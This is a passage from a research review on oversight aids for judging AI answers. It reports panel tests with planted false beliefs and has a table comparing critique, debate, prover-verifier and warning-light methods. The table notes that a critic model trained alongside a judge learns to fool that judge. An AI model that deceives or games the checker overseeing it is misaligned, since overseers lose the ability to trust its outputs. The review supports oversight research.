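Adding more judges of the same kind didn't help much either. In one test, the researchers gave some judges a false background belief and had panels of seven discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. This supports using models from several companies for warnings as well, although planted beliefs may affect judges differently from the mistakes models naturally share.

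### The aids compared

The gains below use different scores and baselines, so a larger number doesn't mean a better aid.

| Aid | Type of judge | Baseline | Gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique (McAleese and colleagues) | Paid programmers | Reviewing alone | More complete reviews | Invented faults |
| Critique (Elasky and colleagues) | Weaker models | Model arguing for its own answer | 7 to 16 points of F1 in three pairings, none in two | Critic must know more than the judge, and the judge must check it |
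| Critic during training (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) | Weaker model | Same training without a critic | 2.1 points of peak accuracy, and a slower decline | Critic learns to fool the judge unless its length is limited |
| Debate between people (Michael and colleagues) | People who couldn't read the story | Consultant wrong half the time | 10 points | Easy baseline; no gain with GPT-4 as debater |
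| Debate between models (Khan and colleagues) | People and models who couldn't read the story | Consultant wrong half the time | 10 points for people, 22 for models | Depends on verified quotations |
| Debate with nothing hidden (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) | Weaker models | Judge answering alone | Small or none | Judge rejects more right answers than with an open consultant |
| Debate on unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | Lay people | Their own earlier answers | 16 points | Low starting point; mixed results for model judges |
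| Solutions written to be checked (Kirchner and colleagues) | Small verifier model | Ordinary solutions | Reasoning that is easier to follow | Possible loss of accuracy; readable errors |
| Accuracy reminder and warning lights (Qazi's group) | AI-trained physicians | Advice without warnings | 7.6 points | Models giving the warnings may share the error |
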